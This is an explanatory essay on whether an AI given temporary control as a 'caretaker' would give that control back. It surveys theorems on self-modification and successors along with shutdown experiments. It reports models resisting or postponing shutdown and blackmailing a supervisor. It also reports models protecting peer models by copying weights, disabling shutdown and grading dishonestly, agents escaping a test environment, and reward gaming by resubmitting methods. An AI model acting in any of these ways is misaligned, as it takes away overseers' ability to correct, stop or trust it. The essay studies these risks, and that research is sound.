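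In this example, the founders would have to catch more than one in ten of the AIs that planned to stay. If they caught only 5 per cent of them, planning to stay would be worth 0.95 × 100 = 95, and even the updateless caretaker would stay.

Demski and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, an updateless agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. One assumption is that the agent's rewards depend on how it behaves, not on how it thinks, since otherwise someone could reward it for changing how it thinks. The easiest version of the proof is for an agent that chooses its whole policy at once. They find this version unsatisfying because a powerful agent can't plan every response in advance and has to trust its future decisions.

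Demski and colleagues therefore prove a version for an agent that makes one decision at a time, but this version needs much stronger assumptions. A self-modification may change the agent's response to only one situation, and it may not force further self-modifications. The agent must also know how good its best future choice will be before it knows what that choice is. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it.

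The conclusion also covers only what the agent strictly prefers, so an agent that thought two versions of itself equally good might still switch to one that never left. Demski and colleagues describe their results as mathematical sketches and say that such theorems are still far from offering much practical advice. They also expect more realistic theorems to keep some limits on self-modification, because an agent that learns from experience cannot observe all the consequences of a permanent change.

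They apply the same notion of trust to people. An AI that trusted people would be content to let them make their own decisions. A caretaker AI that saw officials as slow and careless might instead want to improve them before it left, by managing what they learned or choosing their replacements. Its commitment could survive every rewrite, but it would be handing control to people it had shaped to suit itself.

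### Helpers that keep running

An AI can keep its own promise to shut down even if it has built another AI that made no such promise. Suppose that in year 15 the caretaker builds a faster system to take over its monitoring. In year 30 the governments press the shutdown button, and the caretaker stops at once. The new system continues to block research projects because it wasn't designed to stop when the button is pressed.

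This could happen without any intention to deceive. If a helper that obeys shutdown orders takes slightly more resources to build or works slightly less well, a caretaker that cares only about its own shutdown will build one that doesn't obey them. Soares and colleagues included obedient successors in their requirements, but concluded that nobody had yet shown a proposal to meet them all, leaving even their simple version of the problem wide open.

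A caretaker may also have a positive reason to build helpers that never stop. *A Shutdown Problem Proposal* points out that an agent that pursues its normal task until someone presses the button might build helpers that pursue the same task and resist shutdown. The task would then continue after the agent had stopped. The paper proposes putting two smaller agents inside the AI, one that pursues the normal task and one that pursues shutdown, and requiring both to agree to every action.

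The shutdown agent could then refuse to approve a helper that would keep running. It would also have a reason to veto any rewrite that removed its veto. This gives the design an advantage over a single agent that sees no drawback to an unstoppable helper. But much depends on what happens when the two agents disagree. If the AI does nothing until they agree, the shutdown agent could refuse every useful action until it got what it wanted.

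Designers could instead broaden the commitment, so that the caretaker's goal is for everything it has built to stop. They would then have to decide what the commitment covers. It should cover a copy of the caretaker and a helper that the caretaker trained. It is less clear whether it should cover an ordinary program that engineers wrote with the caretaker's advice, or a power station that the caretaker designed. The caretaker's influence could continue through any system the rule wrongly leaves out, but a rule that is too broad might lead it to dismantle much of the world's infrastructure before it stops.

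### An AI with an alignment problem of its own

Building a successor is also risky for the AI that builds it. In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2018), the economist Joshua Gans argues that this risk might lead a dangerous AI to hold itself back. In his model, any agent can take everything owned by a less powerful one. An AI that wants to make paperclips begins with no power and can gain it only by switching on another AI that specialises in acquiring power.

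Such a specialist would soon be stronger than its maker and take the maker's resources. The paperclip AI would end up with no paperclips, so it would never switch the specialist on. It would still switch on an AI that specialises in research, because it could withhold resources from that one.

The paperclip AI might try to program the specialist to gather resources, hand them over and then stop. Gans replies that the specialist could never be certain that its maker no longer needed it. Since being switched off is irreversible, the specialist would keep running and gathering power in case it was still needed, so the paperclip AI would have trouble getting it to give up control.

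*AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib, 2024) extends the argument without assuming that an AI has to improve itself through specialists. Salib imagines an AI that values making paperclips and copies this goal into a more capable AI. If each counts only the paperclips it makes itself, the two compete for the same metal, and the original has created a rival that will probably win. Even millions of exact copies might compete if each copy's goal referred to that copy.

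Salib thinks the outcome depends on the order in which AIs acquire three abilities: improving themselves, recognising the danger of doing so, and aligning the improved version with their current goals. He expects them to recognise the danger first, since most people can understand it but very few can advance the state of the art in AI. He expects alignment to come last because there seem to be many more ways to build a capable AI than a capable and aligned one. In that case, AIs at roughly the human level would refuse to improve themselves until they had solved alignment, which would give people time to solve it first.

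If Salib has the order wrong and alignment comes before self-improvement, alignment must be easier than he thinks. He argues that this would also be good news, because people can already improve AI and would probably soon learn to align it.

Both arguments have a gap that is important for a caretaker. Gans admits that his result fails if an AI can improve itself as a single system while keeping its original goals, which is the goal of research on tiling agents. A method that let a caretaker pass on its commitment to leave would also let a dangerous AI pass on its own goals, and would remove its reason for holding back from improving itself.

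Caution about successors would not always help people either. Goertzel's nanny is supposed to hand the world to a more intelligent AI, and Gans and Salib's reasoning suggests it would be afraid to. Salib adds that AIs worried about being replaced might try to stop people from building better ones by corrupting their data, putting bugs in their code or leading them to false results. He thinks this could be useful, because it could prevent people from creating a superintelligence they can't control. But a caretaker's term is meant to end when researchers find out how to build a safe advanced AI. If the caretaker feared any AI more capable than itself, it would have a reason to sabotage that research.

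Competition between AI developers could also make an AI's reluctance irrelevant. Salib accepts that people might build more capable systems themselves, whatever the existing ones preferred.

### Training the next model

The theorems about self-modification describe an agent with a known utility function that it can inspect and copy. Developers train today's leading AI systems by adjusting billions of weights until the system does well on some measure. For such a system, rewriting itself would mostly mean training the next model. The developers know that measure, but neither they nor the system can read its learned goals from the weights.

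Two models trained with the same rewards can end up with different goals. In Salib's example, an AI rewarded for making paperclips comes to value bending metal. It uses the same rewards to train a more capable AI, which discovers that casting metal is quicker and comes to value casting instead. The second AI makes more paperclips, but the first considers it a failure because it doesn't value bending metal.

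Something similar happened in an experiment Salib describes, in which researchers trained an AI to open locked chests in a virtual world. It needed a key for each chest, and during training there were always more chests than keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. The researchers then put it in a world with twice as many keys as chests. It still collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. It had apparently learned to value the keys themselves.

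A commitment to leave could go wrong in the same way. Suppose a caretaker trains its successor with drills in which officials announce a solution and the successor earns a reward for handing over control. In every drill, the announcement arrives as a signed message from the same office. The successor might learn to respond to the signed message rather than to the existence of a solution. It would then pass every drill but stay in power if the real announcement came from a different office, or hand over control if someone forged the signature.

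Small risks would also add up over many generations. If each new model had a 95 per cent chance of inheriting the commitment intact, and a lost commitment never came back, the chance that it survived 20 generations would be 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent. Raising that to 95 per cent would require each model to have about a 99.7 per cent chance of inheriting it. Developers could improve these odds by testing each model and retraining any that failed, as long as the tests could detect slight changes to the commitment.

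Developers already use AI systems to write some of the code for building new ones, and the systems generally do the work they are given. This is some evidence against Salib's prediction that capable AIs would decline to improve AI until they had solved alignment. The evidence is limited because his argument concerns AIs that pursue their own goals and understand what a successor might do to them, and present systems may not be like that. Still, it suggests that people should not count on an AI's caution about its successors to slow AI improvement. For now, the humans who supervise the work can refuse to release a new model that has lost a commitment its predecessor had, but a caretaker that trained its own successors without supervision would have to make that decision itself.

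## Do today's AI systems let themselves be stopped or replaced?

Today's leading AI systems usually, but not always, stop when someone clearly tells them to. The wording of the order and where it comes from can greatly affect whether they stop. Researchers have tested this mainly on language models working as *agents*, which write commands for a computer to run, read the results, and decide what to do next.

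### Maths problems and a shutdown script

In 2025, Jeremy Schlatter and two colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, gave thirteen leading models a list of maths problems. The models had to run a command to get each new problem. Partway through, they were told that running it again would start a script that shut them down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. Some models did so by rewriting or bypassing the shutdown instruction.

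According to Thorstad, the three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted shutdown between 88 and 95 per cent of the time when researchers had not told them to allow it. With an instruction to allow shutdown in the user's message, the rate fell to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67 per cent of the time when told to allow the shutdown even if it interfered with the task. Its rate fell to 2 per cent only when the instruction took priority over "literally any other instruction".

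Benavoli and colleagues report that most models were also more likely to resist shutdown when the instruction to allow it was in the *system prompt* than when it was in the user's message. Developers use the system prompt to give a model standing instructions, which they usually intend to take priority over anything in the user's messages. This is a problem for a caretaker AI, because its designers would naturally put the rule about giving up control in the system prompt.

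### Survival, or a job to finish?

A model that disables a shutdown script might be trying to preserve itself, or only trying to finish the maths problems, or it might be confused about which of two conflicting instructions to follow.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* supports the second explanation. The company's researchers read the reasoning its model Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote during Palisade's test and concluded that the model was misguidedly trying to complete what it saw as its main goal. The model stopped resisting when they told it that allowing the shutdown took priority.

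Thorstad describes two further results from the same team. Three leading models stopped resisting shutdown when the instructions explained that they could shut down by continuing to ask for the next problem. They also stopped resisting when the researchers told them they would be wiped and replaced by a more capable system. A model that cared about its own survival should have resisted more after learning this, so the result is good evidence that these models were not trying to preserve themselves.

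A model that bypasses a shutdown script to finish its maths problems can be a worry even if it doesn't care about survival. It is doing much the same as Russell's coffee-fetching robot, which disables its off switch so that it can fetch the coffee. In the models the DeepMind team tested, a clear instruction was enough to prevent this.

Thorstad accepts that some models resist shutdown in some situations, but doubts that we can infer much about catastrophes from this. Palisade studied a single harmless task, and Grok 4 accounted for most of the resistance that remained when models were clearly instructed to allow shutdown. He thinks the results for the other twelve models might even count as evidence against widespread resistance. That is reasonable for models given the instruction, but without it, o3 and GPT-5 resisted nearly every time.

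In a more alarming experiment, published in 2025, Anthropic gave its model Claude 4 access to fictional emails showing that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut the model down at 5 p.m. The model threatened to expose the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

The prompt may explain much of the behaviour here too. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, Fortune, 2026) describes a March 2026 Google DeepMind study of experiments in which models used blackmail or sabotage to avoid shutdown. The researchers traced the behaviour largely to prompts that stressed the importance of achieving the original goal. Without that language, the risk dropped to almost nothing. They added that businesses almost never write such prompts.

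The designers of a caretaker would probably stress that it must not fail, because they would be asking it to keep dangerous AI from getting loose anywhere in the world.

### Sixty-three thousand orders to stop

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on a much larger scale. They took recordings of agents at work, cut each one off at some point, inserted an order to stop, and asked a model to respond. The model could stop, postpone stopping, refuse, or first ask for a check of the order's digital signature, which would show whether it came from the authorised operator.

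The recordings came from three sources: SWE-bench Verified, a set of bugs in real software for agents to fix; Terminal-Bench 2, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands; and SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents. The researchers tested seven models on 50 tasks or conversations from each source, with six versions of the order and ten interruption points, for a total of 63,000 tests.

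Overall, the models failed to obey in 0.8 per cent of the SWE-bench tests, 3.6 per cent of the Terminal-Bench tests and 1.4 per cent of the SWE-chat tests. The next table gives the results for Terminal-Bench, where the models differed most. In the middle column, the order was plain text and the model could not check who had sent it. In the last column, the researchers hid an order to stop inside a file or database result that the model read while working, so stopping was the mistake.

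| Model | Disobeyed a genuine order, signature check available | Disobeyed a genuine order, no check | Stopped for a planted order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

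Grok 4.6 was among the most compliant models, although Grok 4 had resisted shutdown the most in Palisade's test. The tests are too different to show that xAI fixed the problem, but they show that one test of one model is weak evidence about the next model.

The last two columns show why obedience alone is a poor measure. Gemini 3.1 Pro rarely ignored a genuine order, but anyone who could insert a sentence into one of its files could usually stop it. A caretaker AI that behaved this way might give up control to a forger. Qwen ignored every planted order but also nearly half of the genuine ones, so a caretaker that behaved like it might dismiss the real order as a forgery.

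Six of the seven models disobeyed less often on Terminal-Bench when the signature check was available. But some models requested the check and carried on even after it confirmed that the order was genuine. This happened in roughly 180 of the 21,000 responses in the SWE-chat tests, and accounted for 61 per cent of the disobedience there.

Biyani and colleagues used another AI model to sort the reasons that disobedient agents gave. On Terminal-Bench, the most common reason was that the order looked suspicious (39 per cent), and most of those responses came from Qwen. In the SWE-chat tests, the most common was that the task came first (26 per cent). In one case, Kimi confirmed that a shutdown order was genuine but postponed it because it had finished its repair and not yet submitted it. A caretaker with worldwide duties would always have unfinished work that it could give as a reason to postpone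 a shutdown.

Some agents treated the order to stop as a reason to hurry. After a warning that it had used 95 per cent of its budget and must stop immediately, Kimi wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". Agents often gave no reason for disobeying, as in about half of the disobedient responses on SWE-bench. The reasons they did give may not have caused their behaviour.

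The wording of the orders also affected how often models disobeyed. When the signature check was available, they disobeyed least often when told that the task had been cancelled and nobody would use their changes. This fits the idea that models carry on in order to finish the job, since a cancelled task leaves them nothing to finish. But without the check, they disobeyed least often when a human overseer ordered an emergency halt, so unfinished work is probably not the whole explanation.

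Agents also disobeyed more often as they got further into the SWE-bench tasks, with the rate rising from 0.3 per cent near the beginning of the recordings to 1.2 per cent near the end, and from 1.6 to 6.1 per cent for DeepSeek. On Terminal-Bench, though, the rate peaked around the middle and then fell.

These rates matter less for today's systems than they would for a caretaker. If a coding agent ignores an order, its operator can send another or end the program. Neither would be much use against an AI that could stop people from switching it off.

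### Protecting other models

A caretaker would have to shut down other AI systems, and perhaps eventually help replace itself. Researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz reported in 2026 that leading models sometimes prevent people from shutting down other models.

Kahn describes experiments set in a fictional AI company, where one model had to grade another model's work or manage the files containing that model's weights. If it did the job faithfully, the company would shut the other model down. Nobody asked it to prevent this, but all seven models in the study did so at significant rates. They raised the other model's marks, disabled the mechanism for shutting it down, or copied its weights to another server. Some graded dishonestly only when they thought nobody was watching.

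Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism in 99.7 per cent of trials when it had a history of working well with the other model. Gemini 3 Pro copied the other model's weights in up to 97 per cent of trials. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 usually resisted openly, refusing to do the work, calling the shutdown unethical, and arguing that the other model deserved an appeal.

The models also treated their own shutdown differently when another model was present. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown mechanism in 31 per cent of trials when it knew of another model, and in 1 per cent when it did not. Dawn Song, who led the research, told Kahn that the prompts did not stress the importance of finishing the task. DeepMind's explanation for the blackmail experiments therefore doesn't obviously apply here.

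Song does not know what explains the results. The models may have been playing a role or copying patterns from their training data. Safety training may also have taught them an idea of harm that they apply to other AI systems as well as people. A later article in Fortune (2026) quotes the researchers as suggesting "a general aversion to causing perceived harm to other agents". If this explanation is right, training a model to be kind made it harder to replace, which would be awkward for AI developers.

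The story about a fictional company probably made role-playing more likely, and rates as high as 97 per cent apply to particular set-ups rather than ordinary use. But Gemini 3.1 Pro frequently copied weights when the researchers ran it in software that companies use to build real agents.

If a caretaker behaved like this, it might overlook a dangerous AI that it was supposed to block. A caretaker made up of many copies might be especially hard to dismiss, because each copy could protect the others. Officials replacing the caretaker with a safer successor would have to shut down the old model, but the caretaker might protect that model and might be managing its files.

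### Going beyond the job

An AI can obey every order to stop and still take powers that nobody gave it. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) describes how OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company.

If a company's internal tests showed that a new model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope, the company could hold back the release. It would still control the model and would lose little more than time and money by waiting. Governments would find it far harder to withdraw a caretaker with the same fault if it were already running the world's defences against dangerous AI.

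The fault would also complicate a handover. Officials might take back every power they had granted the caretaker without knowing about others it had acquired on its own.

### Training an agent not to care how long it runs

Most designs for making an AI willing to stop have not been built. One exception is Thornley's proposal for an agent with no preference between lives of different lengths. He and four co-authors first tried to train simple agents of this kind in *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* (2025). *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to more capable agents and to a language model.

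The agents move around a small grid and collect coins of different values. They shut down after a fixed number of steps, but each grid has a button that delays the shutdown. An ordinary agent learns to press the button whenever this lets it reach a more valuable coin. To prevent that preference from forming, the researchers have the agent play the same grid many times and pay it less for repeatedly choosing a run of the same length. For collecting a coin of value *c* in the *i*th run, it receives:

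reward = λ^(*a* − (*i* − 1)/*k*) × *c*/*m*

Here *a* is the number of earlier runs in which the agent chose the same length, *k* is the number of lengths available, and λ is a number between 0 and 1. *m* is the highest total value of coins the agent could collect in a run of that length. Dividing by *m* makes the best short run worth as much as the best long one.

Suppose λ is 0.9, and the agent chose the long run the first time. If it chooses the long run again and collects everything it can, it receives 0.9^0.5, or about 0.95. If it switches to the short run and does the same, it receives 0.9^(−0.5), or about 1.05. It would do well to alternate between the two lengths, but it can't remember its earlier choices. Its best policy is therefore to choose each length with equal probability, and then collect as much as it can in the time it has.

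Cullen and colleagues trained their agents on 976 grids, none larger than five squares by five, and tested them on 200 new ones. They scored neutrality from 0, for an agent that always chose the same length, to 1, for an agent that chose both equally often. The specially trained agents scored about 0.75, the score of an agent that chooses one length 79 per cent of the time. Agents with ordinary training scored 0. The specially trained agents also collected more of the coin value available in the time they had chosen, about 74 per cent compared with 64 to 67 per cent for the ordinary agents.

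That comparison leaves out part of the loss in performance. Suppose the best coin an agent can collect is worth 2 in a short run and 4 in a long run. An ordinary agent always takes the long run and gets 4. A perfectly neutral agent takes each run half the time and averages 3, but both agents get full marks on the measure because each collected the best coin for the length it chose. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from usefulness in the everyday sense. Thorstad's objection that such training would reduce performance is therefore still open.

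The researchers also described similar choices in words and trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model from Meta, on 400 of them. In 1,000 new cases, the ordinary version always pressed the button and took the more valuable coin. The specially trained version pressed the button in 436 cases and always took the best coin for the length it had chosen.

The researchers then offered the model a chance to influence a human overseer, which would reduce oversight and raise the model's expected reward. On 100 prompts, the ordinary version took the chance 91 per cent of the time and the specially trained version 47 per cent. An agent that had merely learned to choose at random would also take it about half the time, so this result alone doesn't show that the model had become unwilling to influence people. The group's later tests on larger models are more encouraging because the rate fell well below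 half.

Even so, the models were answering multiple-choice questions about a game, and nobody has yet shown that the training would still work in an agent that spends days on a real task. An AI that tried to influence its overseers even a quarter of the time would also be a terrible caretaker.

### From obeying an order to ending a term

*ShutdownMod* starts when the order to stop arrives. Biyani and colleagues point out that an agent that manipulated its operator into never sending the order would pass as fully obedient. Palisade's test covers part of this gap because the models could tamper with the shutdown script, but it didn't give them months to make themselves indispensable or influence the people in charge.

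The agents in Biyani and colleagues' tests were also working on tasks somebody had just given them. Training might give a future AI a goal of its own, which it might keep pursuing even after an instruction that would make it drop a maths problem.

Developers would also need to know whether good behaviour in a test would continue in a slightly different situation. Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024) proved in *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents* that it sometimes does. Suppose that, in the test, every agent whose performance is within a certain distance of the best possible shuts down within 10 steps on average. In a sufficiently similar environment, every agent within half that distance will then shut down within 11 steps on average.

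The guarantee fails if an agent can "play dead" by entering a state that closely resembles shutdown but from which it can return. An arbitrarily small change to the environment can create such a state. For example, a caretaker might have one if a forgotten backup could restart it after the official shutdown. The theorem also requires developers to know what the agent is rewarded for and how similar the two environments are. Nobody could measure how similar a coding test is to thirty years of running the world's AI defences.

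None of the systems in these experiments held lasting authority, and none had to judge whether its term was over. Either a person or a script told the system to stop, or the shutdown came at a time someone else had set. Researchers could test that judgment by giving an agent a long-running role and a condition for ending it, letting the condition come true without announcing it, and checking whether the agent notices, reports it and hands over its work.

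## How would anyone know that the humans' solution is good enough?

When the researchers in the opening example announce their solution, the caretaker's release condition is met only if the solution works. Testing it by building a superintelligent AI would be unsafe because a failure might be irreversible, so somebody has to judge the solution beforehand, on incomplete evidence.

### What would count as a solution

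The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives a precise definition in the first essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* People have solved the problem if they have done four things:

- avoided a loss of control, in which AIs that seek power against their makers' intentions become the dominant actors on the planet;
- gained access to the main benefits of superintelligent AI;
- built superintelligent AI agents;
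- become able to draw on those agents' main useful abilities safely.

He distinguishes solving the problem from *avoiding* it and from *handling* it. Avoiding it means not building superintelligent agents, while handling it means building them but being able to use them safely only for some tasks, such as mathematics. If the caretaker were only somewhat smarter than people, the world would still be avoiding the problem.

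This definition would be awkward to use as the condition for the caretaker to give up control. Humans meet it only once somebody has built superintelligent agents, which the caretaker exists to prevent. The caretaker would have to either let one project build them before giving up control, or give up control based on a design that nobody had tried at full scale.

Carlsmith's definition of a solution does not require people to be able to make AI safe at every level of ability, to keep up with reckless competitors while doing so, or to rule out a loss of control forever. It also does not require the AI to share exactly the values that people would endorse on reflection. People who had solved the problem in his sense could get safe help from superintelligent AI with these further goals.

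The caretaker's release condition would have to specify which of these standards applied. If the caretaker waited for permanent safety, it might never give up control. But Carlsmith's own standard is too weak, because he allows that people could meet it when a rogue AI was already loose, or when the group with the solution couldn't stop its rivals. He also treats handing civilisation over entirely to AIs as a separate question. Goertzel's nanny would hand control to a more intelligent successor, so it would need a stronger solution than a caretaker that returned its powers to people.

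### Plausible, tested and proven

A plausible solution is a design with an argument that experts find convincing. It would justify paying for experiments and building small versions, but not much more, because experts are often convinced of things that are false. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, give the example of the luminiferous aether, a substance that nineteenth-century physicists widely believed carried light waves. Physicists gave it up only after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905, though their mistake did little harm in the meantime.

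Testing would show that a solution worked on AIs that people could contain if it failed. That would justify using it on AIs of similar ability in similar conditions, but whether the caretaker could leave would depend on how well the solution worked on much more capable AIs. Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, say that people can reliably test alignment methods only on models weaker than humans, whose misbehaviour is often easy to catch.

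A proven solution comes with a formal proof that the design has a stated property under stated assumptions. People could rely on that property wherever the assumptions held, but they would need some other reason to believe that the assumptions did hold and that the property was the one they needed.

Even a proof leaves some chance that the solution is unsound, so the caretaker has to decide how large a chance it can accept.

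### How sure the caretaker would have to be

Suppose a handover is worth *V* if the solution is sound and costs *L* if it is unsound, while continued care is worth *W*. If *p* is the probability that the solution is sound, handing over is worth *pV* − (1 − *p*)*L* on average. That exceeds *W* only if

*p* > (*W* + *L*)/(*V* + *L*)

| Value of a sound handover (*V*) | Value of continued care (*W*) | Cost of an unsound handover (*L*) | The solution must be at least this likely to be sound |
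|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 91% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 10 | 95% |
| 1 | 0 | 100 | 99% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 75% |
| 1 | −5 | 10 | 45% |

An honest caretaker using the second row would stay even if it thought the solution was 90 per cent likely to work. It might stay for decades while researchers dealt with one doubt after another. It would look to the officials just like a caretaker that had no intention of leaving.

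The officials might agree with the caretaker's estimate of 90 per cent and still want it to hand over control. If they thought a failed handover would be only as bad as a successful one would be good, as in the fourth row, 75 per cent would be enough for them. They might also value the caretaker's rule less than it does. A caretaker that considered its rule as good as a successful handover would set *W* equal to *V*, and its threshold would be 100 per cent. People who suspected that the caretaker was dangerous should set *W* below zero, as in the last row, and might reasonably accept a solution that was more likely to fail than to work.

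The designers could reduce this disagreement by fixing *V*, *W* and *L* before they switched the caretaker on, so that it only had to estimate *p*. A dishonest caretaker could still understate *p*. The officials could ask it to say in advance which test results would raise its estimate, and grow suspicious if it found a new objection every time the researchers produced those results. This would be weak evidence of dishonesty, because honest research also turns up new objections. Handing over control on a timer would avoid the calculation but ignore *p*.

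More tests can help. Suppose the caretaker starts out 50 per cent sure that the solution is sound, and a test passes every sound solution and catches 80 per cent of unsound ones. If the solution passes, the caretaker should be 83 per cent sure of it. If it then passes a second, independent test of the same quality, the caretaker should be 96 per cent sure, which is enough for the second row of the table. But if the second test misses exactly the same flaws as the first, the caretaker should still be only 83 per cent sure.

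In 2004, Yudkowsky's rule was to trust nothing until you have seen it work better than you do. One advantage of this rule is that it replaces an estimate with a record that other people can inspect. An airline could apply it to an automatic landing system by comparing thousands of the system's landings with those of human pilots.

The rule is harder to apply to the caretaker's decision. It requires trials whose failure people would survive, and there may be no such trial of a superintelligent AI. If the caretaker applied the rule to people, they could not show that they guarded the world better than it did while it was doing all the guarding. It would first have to let them run part of the defences for several years. Even then, the results could be misleading, because the caretaker would be ready to rescue them.

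### Is checking easier than finding?

People can often recognise a good answer that they could not have found. A sudoku may take an hour to solve and a minute to check. The alignment researchers Paul Christiano and Jan Leike have argued that solutions in alignment research are also easier to check than to find. If so, people could leave the search for a solution to AIs, perhaps including the caretaker, and judge the results themselves.

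John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, disputes this. Checking a solution can be harder than producing one when people don't know what a mistake would look like. A programmer can write a short program without a secret back door by not putting one in, but to show that a stranger's million-line program has none, she would have to rule out every way of hiding one. A solution from an AI might be more like the stranger's program than like a sudoku.

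Bowkis and colleagues call a task *crisp* if experts reliably agree on what counts as success, as with proving a theorem, and *fuzzy* if reasonable experts may disagree, as with deciding what an experiment implies. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to check, such as deciding whether a photograph contains a bus. Fuzzy tasks are dangerous when human judgement is systematically wrong, and Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment research is full of such tasks. For example, researchers cannot directly measure whether a superintelligent AI would betray them if it got the chance, so they measure something else, such as its honesty in tests, and judge how strong that evidence is.

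An AI's research could therefore pass extensive human checks and still be catastrophically wrong, even if the AI had not tried to deceive anyone. Training an AI to produce work that people approve of removes only the mistakes they notice. AIs also make mistakes that people would not think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an AI that names a test file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model under test what the researchers are looking for. In most sciences, later work eventually exposes such errors, but in alignment the first sign of an error might be the disaster that the research was supposed to prevent.

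Christiano and Leike's view is more convincing for tasks with clear criteria for success, which include much useful alignment work. But there are hardly any clear criteria for deciding whether to release a caretaker.

### What AI researchers have managed so far

AIs already do well at alignment research when a test can score the result. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked AI agents to reduce ten known faults in language models, including deception, power seeking and telling users what they want to hear. Each agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, read earlier research, proposed a training method, spent about 30 minutes training a small model with it, and received a score. It could repeat this for up to 48 hours.

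A method's score was the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. For example, a method that raised a model from 60 to 80 per cent closed half the gap. For all ten faults, the top method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 human researchers for ideas. The agents found a better method for all seven faults the researchers worked on, after 6.4 hours on average. But the researchers had at most eight hours each and could not improve an idea after seeing its score, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison.

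One of their smaller experiments is closer to the caretaker's problem, because a weaker AI worked on a stronger one. Over about 60 hours, Claude Sonnet 5 looked for ways to train an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The best version it produced scored 65 per cent on an automated audit of the ten faults, compared with 72 per cent for the model Anthropic released. This is an impressive result, but the audit covered only faults people already knew how to look for. Chen and colleagues warn that the agents have no score to improve when nobody has built a test for a fault because it is new or too rare.

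They also flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods as cheating. In 26 of these cases, the agent resubmitted the same method, hoping to get a better score by luck. One agent described this as "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". A panel judging solutions for the caretaker could also accept an unsound one by chance if it saw enough of them. If the panel accepted 5 per cent of unsound solutions, and its mistakes were independent, it would have a 64 per cent chance of accepting at least one if researchers brought it 20.

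AI agents have done much worse on open-ended questions. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the main questions from two unpublished papers on AI and gave each to an agent with six days and $3,000 of computing credit for the model. The researchers who wrote those papers had spent months on the same questions. They graded the agents' papers and rejected both, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

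The agents did all the engineering without help, but they struggled, mostly with judgement. They tested ideas on data sets that were too small and presented the failures as real findings. Within ten hours, both had given up their most ambitious aims, and they finished with more than half their credit unspent. Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew an AI had written them. A second run with a different model on one of the questions failed in nearly all the same ways. Kirgis and colleagues plan to try newer models.

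The agents also sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which found many of the faults that the human authors later raised. The agents responded by adding caveats and continuing. This supports the claim that checking a solution is easier than finding one, since AIs could identify the faults but could not fix them. However, the support is limited because the reviewers never accepted a draft. A reviewer that rejected everything would also have been right about these papers, but governments could not use it to recognize a sound solution.

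### Seven hundred proofs at once

An AI's work should be easiest to check in mathematics. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model on the code-sharing site GitHub. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they came from a test of the model on roughly 4,000 problems. About 42 per cent of the main results had a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

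OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day later. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), a sign error had invalidated a central argument and a construction that two other manuscripts used. The company revised 14 others. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his area. He thought seven were relevant and found that only one had a formal check.

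Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology told Scientific American that he expected most of the results to be right or repairable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Infobae reports that he also wanted OpenAI to publish the problems its model had failed to solve. The caretaker's panel would need to know about failures in alignment too, because one success out of 4,000 attempts may be luck.

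A correct proof may also teach people very little. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reported that mathematicians believed the 166-page proof but had trouble learning anything from it. If a solution to alignment were this hard to learn from, people could build the AI it described but might be unable to repair it or adapt it to new conditions. It is doubtful that they would "know how to build a safe AI", as the caretaker's orders require.

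### Proving the right statement

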